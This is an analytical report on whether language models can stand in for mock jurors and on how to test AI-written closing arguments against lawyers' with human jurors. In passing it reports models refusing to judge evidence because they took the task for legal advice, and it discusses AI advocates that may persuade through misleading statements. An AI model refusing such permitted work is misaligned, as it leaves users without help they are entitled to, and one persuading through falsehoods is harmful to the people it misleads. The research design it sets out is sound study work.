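A simulated juror usually consists of three pieces of text: a profile, a case and a question. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) used 12 profiles. One example describes a 28-year-old white woman who works as a law firm assistant in Chicago and has attended Black Lives Matter protests. Her politics are rated +3 on a scale from −5 (most conservative) to +5 (most liberal). The model receives the profile as a standing instruction, then reads about the defendant, the events and the evidence. It must then choose "not guilty" or one of several charges and explain the choice in about 50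 words.

A setting called temperature controls how much a model's answers vary when it receives the same text repeatedly. "A hundred simulated jurors" can therefore mean a hundred different profiles, or one set of instructions run a hundred times at a temperature high enough to vary the answers, in which case the jurors differ only by chance.

Realistic juror profiles are hard to write. Harrington and Stillwell (2026), in *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, first asked models to invent realistic jurors. Some models refused to judge evidence because they treated the request as one for legal advice. One produced a 102-year-old who worked part-time as a marine biologist and part-time as a DJ. Another produced Michael Scott, a paper-company manager from Scranton, Pennsylvania, and the main character of the television comedy *The Office*. Harrington and Stillwell then gave the models the characteristics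 of real people instead.

### How closely models match people

*LLMs as Jurors* (Sun, Zappalà and colleagues, 2025) repeated an experiment that Fraser and colleagues published in 2023, replacing the 752 university students with language models. The case was presented as an eight-page transcript of a sexual assault trial. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now old models, gave 2,304 judgements in total.

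On average, the models put the probability of guilt at 63.6 per cent, compared with the students' 58.8 per cent. Yet they returned guilty verdicts only 21 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for the students. The models apparently needed to be more certain before convicting. A lawyer would therefore judge simulated jurors slightly too harsh from the probabilities alone but far too lenient from the verdicts alone.

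Running the models more often would not have helped. With 2,304 judgements, the margin of error on the 21 per cent is already less than two points, but the students' figure is still 28 points away. A large simulation precisely estimates the model's answers, which is only useful if people would answer the same way.

Each model's ratings also varied much less than people's. The students' ratings had a standard deviation of 22 to 32 points, depending on the version of the case, while the models' standard deviations ranged from 2.7 for Claude to 11.8 for o1. If Claude's ratings followed a bell curve, 95 per cent would fall between about 57 and 68. Sun and colleagues suggest that such consistency could be an advantage in a legal decision-maker. It is a defect in a rehearsal, however, because Northgate's consultant wants to find the juror who sees the case differently from the others, and a simulated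 jury using Claude would rarely include one.

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok served as the jury in a mock trial at the University of North Carolina in October 2025. Law students acted out the robbery trial of a fictional 17-year-old, and the models received the words as text. ChatGPT leaned towards guilty at first but switched, and the three acquitted him after nearly 13 minutes, according to UNC Hussman, the university's journalism school. Joseph Kennedy, a law professor, had based the trial on a real case in which he was the defence lawyer and the judge convicted the defendant.

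The mock trial covered a single case and compared the models with a judge rather than a jury, so it is weak evidence of how well they imitate jurors. But UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025) reports that the philosopher Matthew Kotzen noticed models giving confidence scores of around 0.55 while describing themselves as undecided. If 0.55 was the probability of guilt, a juror who understood "beyond reasonable doubt" should have acquitted. *From Brainstorming to Juror?*, a law journal's commentary, adds that the models seemingly ignored whether the defendant knew the others involved, which human jurors might well have discussed.

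Harrington and Stillwell tested whether language models can predict how individuals rate evidence. They asked hundreds of people to rate, from 0 to 10, how incriminating each of four pieces of evidence was. They then gave each person's sex, ethnicity, politics, income and education to three models and asked them to predict that person's ratings. GPT-4.1's predictions were off by 2.52 points on average, Gemini 2.5's by 2.93 and Claude Sonnet 4's by 3.36.

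Guessing the group's mean rating for every person, without using the profiles, would have missed by 2.03 points on average, less than any of the models did. Estimating that mean to within a point would require asking about 25 people. Claude's ratings were on average 2.34 points too low, while Gemini's were 0.81 too high. Some models were even less accurate when they simulated people with low incomes, less education or a minority background.

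Harrington and Stillwell then fine-tuned a model (trained it further) on their participants' answers, and they report significant gains in accuracy. That is promising, but with only four pieces of evidence, a model could improve a lot just by learning the average rating for each. A lawyer with a new case needs a model that is also more accurate on evidence nobody has rated yet.

Commercial AI jurors seem to have similar problems. Schweitzer and Salerno (2025) compared the predictions of such products with human decisions in two cases. A consultant on the website of the law firm Holland & Hart quotes them as saying that the predictions differed widely from human decisions and "differ among each other and even within themselves". Northgate might therefore get different forecasts from two products, or from running the same product twice.

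The consultant thinks this is inevitable. A model can explain how to change an oil filter because many people have written about it, but nobody has written about how jurors will react to a new lawsuit, so the model has to predict their reactions from other cases. That is true, but human consultants also have to predict from other cases, and the three in Murthy and colleagues' study did so with some success. The accuracy of the predictions is what matters, and a firm that sells human advice has a commercial reason to doubt the software.

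### A defendant's statement and 20 models

Wu, of Bosch's AI research division, built the largest of these tests, called JuryBench. GPT-5.4 wrote 500 criminal cases that could go either way, and a practising lawyer reviewed them. Each simulated juror judged a case with and without a statement of about 15 sentences from the defendant, who might claim self-defence, express remorse or appeal for sympathy. An expert scored every possible verdict for severity, from 0 for not guilty to 15 for the most serious crime. Twenty models made more than 400,000 decisions.

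The statement left the verdict unchanged in 68 to 86 per cent of decisions, depending on the model. On average, it made verdicts harsher with 15 of the models and more lenient with the other five. Wu attributes the harsher verdicts to some simulated jurors treating remorse as an admission or finding the statement inconsistent with the evidence.

Most of the study has no human comparison, but Wu also asked 12 Americans without legal training to judge 25 of the cases before and after reading the statement. The table compares them with five of the models on the same cases.

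| Who judged | More lenient after the statement | Harsher | Unchanged | Average change in severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 people | 13% | 17% | 70% | +0.29 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16% | 6% | 78% | −0.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10% | 11% | 78% | +0.11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 15% | 75% | +0.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7% | 17% | 76% | +0.87 |
| Qwen3 | 11% | 22% | 67% | +0.92 |

The people became slightly harsher on average, and so did 16 of the 20 models. Wu presents this as evidence that the models are similar to people, but it is weak evidence because the people's result might be due to chance. The people changed to a more lenient verdict about 40 times and to a harsher one about 50 times, and a fair coin tossed 90 times would split at least that unevenly about a third of the time.

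Some of the models' changes may be noise too. Each simulated juror made only one decision with the statement and one without it, so the benchmark can't show how many verdicts would have changed if Wu had run the same case again. Over all 500 cases, GPT-5.5's verdicts were more lenient with the statement 8.8 per cent of the time and harsher 9.0 per cent of the time, roughly the even split that random variation would produce. A second run without the statement would have shown how much of the change was noise.

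Wu's most consistent finding is that simulated jurors were more lenient towards defendants whose background suited their own politics. The instructions may have encouraged this, since they told each juror that "your role background may affect your decision". They also told jurors to "especially consider" the defendant's speech. A model that follows these instructions will show an effect of background whether or not real jurors would. The comparison with humans could not show whether real jurors have the same bias, because nearly all 12 people described themselves as politically moderate.

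### The 80 per cent rule

To explain why so few verdicts changed, Wu cites a "famous rule" that around 80 per cent of jurors make up their minds after the opening remarks, which would leave little point in testing closing arguments on anybody if it were true. Wu credits the rule to Kalven and Zeisel's *The American Jury*, but the book contains no such finding. Zeisel wrote in 1987 that "we never made such a discovery; we never even asked the question", and pointed out that the words "opening statement" appear nowhere in the book's 438 pages.

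Zeisel suspected that lawyers had confused the rule with the book's finding that a jury's first ballot usually predicts its verdict. Jurors cast that ballot after they have heard all the evidence and both closings, so it doesn't show when they made up their minds. The rule has continued to spread despite his denial. *Beginning the Trial Without Becoming an Outlaw* (Crump, 2026) quotes a trial manual that credits a version of it to Kalven and Zeisel, and the law review's editors added a footnote with Zeisel's correction. *A mind is a terrible thing to change* (De Armas, 2020) reports that Burke, Poulson and Brondino also rejected the rule in 1992.

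Wu's other source for the rule, Polavin's *Do Jurors Decide After Opening Statements?* (2022), calls it a myth. Polavin analysed mock trials run by a trial-consulting firm. Only 26.7 per cent of the 337 mock jurors in one set of 12 trials kept the same leaning from the opening statements to the end, and only 33.2 per cent of the 319 in another set of ten did. Wu cites the article as showing that around 66 to 75 per cent of jurors *did not* change their opinions, apparently mistaking the share who changed for the share who didn't.

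About a quarter of Polavin's mock jurors were unsure after the opening statements, so any who later picked a side counted as having changed. The firm also asked for their leaning several times, which gave them more chances to waver. When Polavin compared only the leaning after the openings with the final one in the first set, 57 per cent matched, which is higher than 27 per cent but still well short of 80.

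The comparison would be poor even if the rule were true, because Wu's simulated jurors had read all the evidence before the defendant's statement, while jurors who have heard only the openings have heard no evidence.

### What the sellers claim

Lawyers are already trying out simulated juries in litigation, according to a July notice from NAFUSA (2026), an association of former US federal prosecutors. NAFUSA's panel on the subject included Reeves and Yeykelis, who ran the Nashville contest between human and simulated jurors. They make the sellers' case in the most detail, and the software they promote comes from Yeykelis's company, Viewpoints.ai.

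Reeves and Yeykelis say the simulation took about a hundredth of the time and cost about a tenth as much. Besides giving a forecast, it lets lawyers question any simulated juror for as long as they like, see which kinds of people lean each way, and rerun the case whenever the evidence changes. They say their software can also judge video of a witness and gives jurors humanlike attention and memory. They recommend it as an additional "data point" alongside human mock trials, which is more modest than the claim on the sales page that it can predict outcomes.

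The two juries split almost identically, but the human jurors would have awarded a little over $50,000 if forced to name a sum, while the simulated jurors awarded $200,000. That difference would matter a great deal to a bar deciding how much to offer in settlement.

The software also combined its 100 jurors into 10,000 different juries and found that a 7 to 5 split for the defendant was the most common result, at 23 per cent. This sounds like a large amount of extra evidence, but the 100 votes are enough to produce it. If 58 of the 100 jurors favoured the defendant, the chance that 12 of them picked at random would split 7 to 5 is

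C(58, 7) × C(42, 5) / C(100, 12) = 0.24

or 24 per cent. Drawing 10,000 juries from the same 100 jurors does nothing to show whether those jurors resemble the people of Nashville.

Comparing AI and human juries fairly takes some care. One consultant recounts running an AI jury and a human focus group on the same case (Nordstrom, *The future of automated justice*). The AI jury emailed him to ask for a missing exhibit, which the focus group had seen. Without that exhibit, any difference between the verdicts could have come from the evidence rather than the jurors.

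In *Why 1,200 Digital Jurors Are Better than Human Ones* (2025), an episode of the podcast More Likely Than Not, a consultant says that his survey platform provides "basically 1,200 digital jurors" for $3,000. The podcast's notes describe software that summarises the jurors' comments, but don't make clear whether the jurors are people answering online or models, so buyers would need to check. Harrington and Stillwell say that many AI tools for jury consulting rely on secret methods that nobody has checked against representative juror data.

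### Whether simulated jurors can rank two arguments

Northgate's lawyer might not mind if simulated jurors are too lenient, as long as she can use them to find out which of two closing arguments is better. As with human mock jurors, a bias that affects both arguments equally cancels out when she compares them.

This stops working when the bias makes nearly all the verdicts the same. In one analysis, Sun and colleagues estimated that Claude's odds of convicting were roughly a fiftieth of o1's. If a juror acquits after both closings, the verdicts don't show which was more persuasive, so a lawyer who wants to rank the closings should ask for a probability instead of a verdict.

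Some evidence suggests that models can get the direction of an effect right. Fraser and colleagues had varied four features of the trial, and the results from Sun and colleagues' models matched the students' on two of them. Both the models and the students were more likely to convict a white defendant than a Black one, and more likely to convict when five people rather than one accused him. The number of accusers had a very large effect in the models. The reported odds ratio of 18 would mean that guilty verdicts rose from about 3 to 39 per cent.

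The other two features had a robust effect on the models but not on the students. The models were harsher when the alleged victim had reported the assault after five years instead of 35. They were also slightly harsher towards a dentist than a landscaper, by about one point in the probability of guilt. An experiment with 752 students could easily have missed an effect that small, so people may show it too.

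The way researchers ask the question can reverse which defendant a model rates as more likely to be guilty. When Sun and colleagues showed o1 two versions of the trial side by side, it always rated the landscaper as more likely to be guilty than the dentist. When the models judged each version separately, they rated the dentist as more likely to be guilty, with no clear difference between models. Real jurors hear only one version of a trial, so separate judgements imitate them better than the side-by-side comparison a lawyer makes by pasting two closings into a chatbot and asking which is stronger.

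Different models can also lead to opposite advice. In JuryBench, Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts suggest that a defendant should make a statement, while Qwen3's suggest that he should stay silent. More remorseful statements tended to make DeepSeek's and Gemini's jurors more lenient but Grok's harsher. The 12 people also became harsher, though they were too few to establish which models were right.

The best reason to hope that language models could stand in for jurors comes from political experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in which conversations persuaded real people more when a second model chose among draft replies. So a model can sometimes recognise the more persuasive argument, at least on political questions and when nobody is arguing the other side.

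Researchers could test whether simulated jurors can do this in a trial by collecting 50 pairs of closing arguments, each pair written for the same side of the same case. They would show each closing to 600 randomly assigned human mock jurors and record which one in each pair won more votes. The seller would have to fix the model, profiles and instructions beforehand, and then predict the 50 winners. Guessing at random would get about 25 right. If the simulation's true success rate were 70 per cent, it would have nearly an 80 per cent chance of doing significantly better than random guessing.

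This would take 60,000 people, fewer than Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited. Smaller groups would make the human results too unreliable to test a simulation against. If one closing is truly five points better than the other, an experiment with 600 human jurors for each will put them in the right order about 96 per cent of the time. With 100 for each, that falls to 76 per cent, and even a perfect simulation would appear to be wrong on about a quarter of such pairs.

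The cases should also be new. Sun and colleagues used a published experiment, and a model might have seen its results in training. Lawyers should predict the winners too, since a simulation that is right 70 per cent of the time is of little use to a lawyer who is already right 75 per cent of the time. AI models should write some of the closing arguments, because a simulated juror might favour text that resembles its own, and a test with only human closings would not detect this.

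A simulation that passed could still badly overstate how much an argument had improved. Suppose a model writes 100 closings whose true effects on people have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the simulation measures each with a random error of 4 points. The top-scoring closing will appear about 11 points better than average, but it will be only about 2 points better on real people. A perfect simulation would have found one that was 5 points better. This is a serious error for someone testing whether an AI model is dangerously persuasive. The simulation could also understate the model's persuasiveness if its arguments work on people who are tired or forgetful and the simulated jurors are neither. Northgate's lawyer has an easier problem, because she can use the simulation to narrow 100 drafts to five, then test those on people.

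## Designing a mock-jury test of an AI advocate

Testing closing arguments on people would also show how an AI advocate compares with a trial lawyer, which tests on simulated jurors can't establish. The closest existing work, *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026), used language models as both the advocates and the judges. Much of its design would also work with human jurors.

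### Four AI advocates and 20 AI judges

Suttle and Lillis wanted cases in which the quality of the argument might matter, so they chose 15 appeals in which at least one judge had dissented, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Since experienced judges had disagreed, a competent person could presumably decide these cases either way. Four models chosen to vary in ability (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) wrote a total of 1,200 arguments of up to 300 words each, covering both sides of every case.

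For each trial, Suttle and Lillis picked a case at random and gave each side an argument by a different advocate. Twenty judges read the facts, the legal question and both arguments, then named a winner. Some of the judges were the same model with a different reasoning setting. Together, the judges made about 24,000 decisions.

Each advocate appeared on either side at random, so if the arguments made no difference, every advocate would win about half the time. Suttle and Lillis define a judge's *pairwise persuadability* as the distance from that even split:

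|*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the numbers of trials each advocate won, and *n* is the number of trials between them. If one advocate wins 75 trials out of 100, the result is |75 − 25| / 200 = 0.25. The highest possible value is 0.5, which occurs when one advocate wins every trial.

Pairwise persuadability is half the difference that switching the advocates makes. Suppose again that 60 per cent of jurors find for Rivera when A represents her and 48 per cent when B does. A then wins 60 per cent of the votes when representing Rivera and 52 per cent when representing Northgate. The average is 56 per cent, which is 6 points above 50 per cent, so pairwise persuadability is 0.06.

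The strongest advocate won between 63 per cent and just over 90 per cent of its trials against the weakest, depending on the judge. Across all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won between 58 and about 70 per cent of trials on average.

The measure can't be negative, so chance alone pushes it above zero. A judge who tossed a coin in 100 trials would score about 0.04 on average. The lowest average score in the study was 0.08, so chance may account for much of it. In a smaller test with human jurors, researchers should report the difference with its sign, so that chance results in opposite directions cancel out.

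### Judges that can't tell arguments apart

A low score may mean that a judge holds firmly to its own view of the case or that it can't tell which argument is better. To distinguish these explanations, Suttle and Lillis asked the judges to decide cases without any arguments, then showed them a single argument for the opposite result.

GPT-5.1 and the much smaller GPT-5-nano averaged similar scores when two advocates competed (0.11 and 0.09, at medium and minimal reasoning settings). Given one argument, GPT-5.1 switched sides 17 per cent of the time and GPT-5-nano 82 per cent. GPT-5.1 seems to have already favoured one side, while GPT-5-nano seems to have sided with almost any argument and so chosen more or less at random when given two opposing ones.

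Suttle and Lillis also reversed the order of the parties in the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. This changed between 11 and 58 per cent of the outcomes, depending on the judge. The highest rate was with GPT-5-nano as judge, compared with the 50 per cent that would change on average if a coin toss decided each trial.

Some of these changes would have happened without the reversal. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed the smallest share of its decisions, 11 per cent. With no arguments to read, it gave its less common answer to a case 8 per cent of the time, so two identical runs would have differed in between 8 and 15 per cent of trials. Its 11 per cent may therefore have nothing to do with order. The evidence of an order effect is clearer for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which changed 18 per cent of its decisions, whereas two identical runs without arguments would have differed in at most 6 per cent of trials.

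Human jurors might also fail to tell good arguments from bad, especially at the end of a long film. A test should therefore include a deliberately poor closing argument, such as one that presents the evidence in a confusing order. If jurors don't prefer a good closing to the poor one, a tie between an AI model and a lawyer is not evidence of how well either one argues.

The model judges' preferences are also a doubtful guide to people's. Suttle and Lillis had two law graduates read 180 pairs of arguments and pick the one more likely to persuade a judge. The graduates agreed on 100 pairs, and chance alone would have produced about 90. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the model judges did. The model judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate rated it lowest. Suttle writes in *Judge Dread?* (2026), an article for Irish lawyers, that nobody knows whether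 the models are more persuadable than human judges, because finding out would mean experimenting on judges; mock jurors are much easier to experiment on.

### What people have judged so far

No published experiment seems to have had human mock jurors judge AI advocacy against lawyers'. Artificial Lawyer's *Lawyer Beats AI In Mock Trial Experiment* describes the closest example, a demonstration at a Sydney festival in 2024. A lawyer represented an audience member accused of using a phone while driving. Another audience member defended the same charge with an AI tool and help from a second lawyer, who wrote prompts. A law professor acted as judge, and the human lawyer won. The professor said that the AI tool had cited legislation incorrectly and that its results depended heavily on the expert prompts. The demonstration had one case, one judge and no jury, so it is weak evidence about AI advocates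 in general, and the tool is now two years old.

Later anecdotes favour AI but are no stronger as evidence. An AI law firm called Garfield beat a solicitor and barrister at a real trial in June 2026, according to Australasian Lawyer's *AI law firm wins at trial in a claimed world first* (2026), but it may have won because it had the better case. *AI in the Courtroom* reports that the Supreme Court advocate Adam Unikowski judged a model's oral argument better than his own in some respects, but he knew which argument was his when he compared them.

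*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people judge a debate between two AI advocates. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement about an obscure scientific or technological subject, and another argued for a false one. People chose the true statement 41 per cent of the time before reading the debate and 58 per cent afterwards. Other people questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for either the true or the false statement, and their accuracy fell from 51 to 49 per cent. The 9-point gap between the final figures has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the direct comparison of debate with a single adviser is inconclusive.

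*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) offers firmer evidence that hearing an opponent protects listeners from being misled. Among people with mainstream views on COVID-19, 9 per cent switched from a correct judgement to an incorrect one after an AI debate, compared with 23 per cent after advice from a single AI model.

These experiments can't show what happens when an AI advocate argues against a human advocate. If the human is much less persuasive, hearing both sides may protect jurors little more than hearing only the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with skilled people, but each listener heard only one of them.

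### The same trial with different closings

Researchers could adapt Suttle and Lillis's design by filming one trial, such as Rivera's claim against Northgate, and varying only the closing arguments. The lawyers and the AI model would have the same transcript, deadline and word limit. Without the word limit, a model could win by saying more, as one seems to have done against the debaters in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. Ten minutes of speech, or about 1,500 words, would be enough for a simple case.

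The researchers would then randomly assign jurors to four versions of the trial.

| Rivera's closing | Northgate's closing | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Lawyer | Compare with the next row to find the AI model's advantage |
| Lawyer | AI | Compare with the row above |
| Lawyer | Lawyer | Show what happens without AI |
| AI | AI | Show what happens when both sides use AI |

If 60 per cent of jurors find for Rivera when the AI model represents her and 50 per cent when the lawyer does, the AI model wins 55 per cent of the votes overall. The version with AI on both sides matters because AI might be better at arguing for injured people than for companies. Verdicts could then change even if both sides had access to the same model.

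Switching sides also deals with two known distortions. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that when AI debaters took turns, the one that spoke second had an advantage, and that models were more persuasive when they defended a position they already favoured. If Northgate always speaks second, the AI model and the lawyer speak second equally often. If the model favours Rivera, this helps it when it argues for Rivera and hurts it when it argues for Northgate.

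Closing arguments also respond to each other. In Carro and colleagues' study, the debaters wrote at the same time in each round and saw only each other's arguments from earlier rounds. A mock-jury test could do something similar by having both advocates submit a closing, read the other's, and add a reply of perhaps 200 words. A human lawyer might do well in the reply by spotting where the AI model had overstated the testimony.

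The comparison is only fair if the lawyers are good and have a reason to try. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their debaters £30 an hour to prepare and their professional fundraisers £140 an hour, with prizes for the best. They also disabled copying and pasting to prevent participants from submitting AI-written text. A closing argument takes much longer to write than a chat message, and a lawyer working at home could easily consult a model. Researchers running a mock-jury test could have the lawyers write in a supervised room, or add a group who use AI openly, which is probably closer to how many lawyers now work.

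### Hiding the author

Jurors who know that a machine wrote an argument may judge it by its source. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate, from 1 to 9, how willing they would be to act on legal advice from lawyers and from GPT-4o. People who didn't know the source rated the model's advice at 7.2 and the lawyers' at 6.7. Those who saw labels rated the model's at 7.4 and the lawyers' at 7.3, a difference that could be due to chance.

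People can sometimes tell who wrote a text even without labels. In another experiment, Schneiders and colleagues removed openings such as "As a lawyer" from three of the model's answers, then asked people to guess the source. Given one text of each kind, a typical participant would have rated the lawyer's as more lawyer-like 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

In a mock trial, the same actors could deliver both the AI-written and the human-written closings. After the verdict, researchers would ask jurors who they thought wrote each one. The researchers shouldn't discard jurors who guess correctly, because someone who found a closing unconvincing might guess "AI" for that reason.

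Using actors removes whatever advantage a lawyer gets from voice, timing and presence, so the test would compare written closings rather than courtroom performances. Hackenburg and colleagues note that people may be more or less persuasive face to face, in places such as courtrooms. Another group of jurors could watch the lawyers deliver their own closings, but the researchers would then have to choose who delivers the AI model's.

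### Checking what the advocates said

Suttle and Lillis told their AI advocates to be honest and faithful to the facts. Researchers testing an advocate on jurors should give the same instruction and then check whether the advocate followed it. Two people who don't know who wrote a closing argument would compare each factual statement with the trial record and mark it as supported, contradicted or missing from the evidence. They would also mark statements that are true but misleading. For example, Northgate's closing could mislead jurors by stressing that no witness saw a light on Rivera's bicycle if nobody asked the witnesses about one.

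Readers' general impressions are a poor substitute for a mock-jury test. Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* describes a blind study by the law professor Julian Nyarko in which 16 law professors preferred AI answers to students' questions over other professors' answers 75 per cent of the time. Stanford University's *AI outperforms law professors in blind study* (2026) reports that they also flagged the AI answers as potentially misleading or harmful far less often. The AI answers may have been better, or their faults may only have been harder to notice.

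Counting the false statements in a closing argument doesn't show whether they won any votes, so an editor would also correct them, changing nothing else, and new jurors would hear the corrected version. If the original wins 58 per cent of the votes and the corrected version wins 52 per cent, six points of the original's support came from the false statements. Detecting a difference that small would take nearly 1,100 jurors in each group.

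Asking jurors what persuaded them would be cheaper but less reliable. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 199 mock jurors divided the blame for harm involving an AI system. Some then learned of a legal rule under which compensation changes abruptly at a certain share of fault. Few changed their findings because of the rule, but those who did tended to justify the change with a new argument about something other than the rule.

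### Strong and weak evidence

All of Suttle and Lillis's cases were hard, so their results don't show whether good advocacy helps the side with better evidence or the side with worse. This matters when deciding whether to worry about AI advocates, because verdicts will follow the evidence more often if AI mostly helps people with strong cases, and less often if it mostly helps those with weak ones.

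The researchers could film two more versions of Rivera's trial. In one, Rivera's case is strong because a traffic camera shows the van entering the junction on a red light. In the other, it is weak because there is no camera and a shopkeeper testifies that the bicycle had no lights. With human lawyers on both sides, 75 per cent of mock jurors might find for Rivera in the strong version and 25 per cent in the weak one. New jurors would then see each version with an AI model in place of Rivera's lawyer.

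The researchers should compare changes in odds rather than percentage points, because doubling the odds in both versions would add 15 points in the weak case but only 11 in the strong one. If the AI model tripled the odds in the strong case, taking support from 75 to 90 per cent, but raised them by only half in the weak one, from 25 to 33 per cent, it would clearly favour the better-supported side. The researchers would need about 430 jurors in each of the four groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that pattern. They should then repeat the test with the AI model on Northgate's side, in case it is just better at representing cyclists.

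### How many jurors the test needs

In the balanced version of the case, suppose again that 60 per cent of jurors would find for Rivera with an AI advocate and 50 per cent with a lawyer. By convention, researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference (the *power* of the test), and accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when there is none. The number of jurors needed in each group, or arm, is about

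*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk and 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. With *p*₁ = 0.6 and *p*₂ = 0.5, *n* is about 385.

That assumes independent votes, cast before any discussion. Afterwards, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*

where *k* is the size of the jury and *r* is the correlation between its members' views. With juries of 12 and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.1. The test needs 385 × 2.1 = 809 jurors in each arm, or 68 juries.

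A correlation of 0.1 is probably too low if juries must agree on a verdict. At 0.5, the test would need 209 juries per arm. If every jury agreed completely, the correlation would be 1 and the test would need 385 juries per arm, because each jury would in effect cast a single vote.

The number of juries needed to compare verdicts depends on how discussion changes the effect. If jury verdicts also differ by 10 points, 50 per cent against 60, the test again needs 385 juries in each arm. But if the initial majority always wins, the same shift among individual jurors raises the share of juries finding for Rivera from 39 to 67 per cent, and about 47 juries in each arm are enough.

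| What researchers compare | Assumption | Needed in each arm |
|---|---|---|
| Private votes before discussion | 50% against 60%, independent | 385 jurors |
| Individual views after discussion | 50% against 60%, correlation of 0.1 | 68 juries (816 jurors) |
| Verdicts | Majorities enlarge the difference to 39% against 67% | 47 juries (564 jurors) |
| Verdicts | Difference stays at 50% against 60% | 385 juries (4,620 jurors) |

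Nobody knows in advance which of the last two rows applies. A sensible design would make the private votes the main result and use 68 juries in each arm to study the discussion. Those juries would provide 816 private votes per arm, enough to detect a difference of about 7 percentage points. That many juries would also be enough to compare verdicts if majorities enlarge the effect, but not if majorities leave it unchanged. The test would need more than twice as many juries as the Scottish experiment. Paying 1,632 people £50 each, as the Scottish researchers did, would cost about £82,000 before any filming or room hire.

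Discussion might also make little difference. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, people read a debate and then discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes, and their accuracy stayed at about 62 to 63 per cent. Real jurors talk for longer and have to reach a verdict, so this is only weak evidence, but it is still a reason to test the closings on individuals online before paying for 136 juries.

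### How many closings the test needs

A test that compares one lawyer's closing with one AI closing can't show whether AI advocates are better than lawyers, even with enough jurors to compare those two texts very precisely. The lawyer's closing may be weaker than their usual work, and the same model might write a much weaker closing on its next attempt.

Suppose support for Rivera varies between pairs of closings with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points because some closings are better than others. If each arm uses only one pair, the margin of error on the difference is at least 14 points, even with a million jurors. With five pairs in each arm, the test needs at least 1,790 jurors per arm to detect a 10-point difference with 80 per cent power. With 20 pairs, it needs about 480, so paying 20 lawyers is probably cheaper than recruiting the extra jurors.

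The 5 points are a guess. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasive skill varied little among people of the same type, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7 points on their opinion scale. If closings vary as little, a few closings would be enough. But Pennington and Hastie changed many verdicts by rearranging the evidence, so differences between closings could be much larger than differences between chats. A pilot with several lawyers would help settle the number.

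Cases vary too, and 20 closing arguments for Rivera can't show how an AI advocate would do in a murder trial. Suttle and Lillis could easily use 15 cases because their judges were models. A test with human jurors might start with three or four cases that differ in what the jury has to decide, such as whom to believe, how to interpret technical evidence and how much money to award.

### Consent and debriefing

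The test depends on not telling jurors whether an AI wrote what they hear, so they can't give fully informed consent at the start. Hackenburg and colleagues obtained consent without telling people whether they were talking to a person or an AI model. Schneiders and colleagues told everyone that the advice came from both lawyers and a language model, without always saying which was which. The second approach seems better for a mock trial. Jurors would know that an AI might have written what they heard, and because they would all get the same warning, it wouldn't favour either advocate. However, the warning might make them more suspicious of both closings than real jurors would have reason to be.

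The consent form should also say that the case is invented, that it involves a serious injury, that researchers will record the discussion, and that jurors can leave without losing their payment. Researchers need spare jurors, as in Scotland, so that they aren't tempted to pressure people to stay. They should also turn away anyone with a current summons for jury service, so that an argument from the experiment doesn't influence a real trial.

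After the final questionnaire, the researchers would tell jurors who wrote each closing and correct any false statements in it. Nobody will act on a false belief about Northgate's driver, because the case is invented. But a closing may also contain false claims about brain injuries, cycling laws or what a jury is allowed to do, and jurors could keep believing these after the study. The researchers should list the specific errors, since a general warning that some statements were inaccurate wouldn't tell jurors which ones to forget. They could also ask a few questions a week later to see whether the corrections worked.

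Jurors should then be able to withdraw their data, because they agreed to take part without knowing who wrote the arguments. A juror's part in a group discussion is harder to withdraw than a questionnaire, but the researchers could delete that juror's words from the transcript and keep the group's verdict, as long as the consent form explained this. They would also have to ask jurors not to reveal the design until the last session is over.

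The lawyers need protection as well. A barrister who loses to a chatbot in a published experiment might lose clients, so researchers should report only group results. They should also tell the lawyers whether anyone may use their closing arguments to train a model.

The data may be the most dangerous product of the test, because someone could use a collection of closings, each with the number of votes it won, to train a more persuasive model. Partly for this reason, Hackenburg and colleagues published 24 example conversations and withheld the rest under a policy of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Withholding texts makes it harder for others to check the results, so researchers running a mock trial could publish the votes and accuracy scores and let outside researchers read the closings under supervision.

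## Rules on selecting, profiling and contacting jurors

Unlike participants in a mock-jury experiment, people summoned for a real trial can't leave early or withdraw their data. Consultants for each side may read their social media, predict their votes and help a lawyer remove them without giving a reason. American law limits this mostly through rules for lawyers, who are responsible for the consultants they hire.

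### Who answers for a consultant

Each US state has its own professional rules for lawyers, usually a version of the Model Rules written by the American Bar Association (ABA), a national lawyers' organisation. A lawyer who breaks them can lose the right to practise. Under Model Rule 5.3, a lawyer who supervises a non-lawyer must make reasonable efforts to ensure that person's conduct is compatible with the lawyer's own duties. If Northgate's lawyer tells a consultant to send a juror a friend request, the state can discipline the lawyer.

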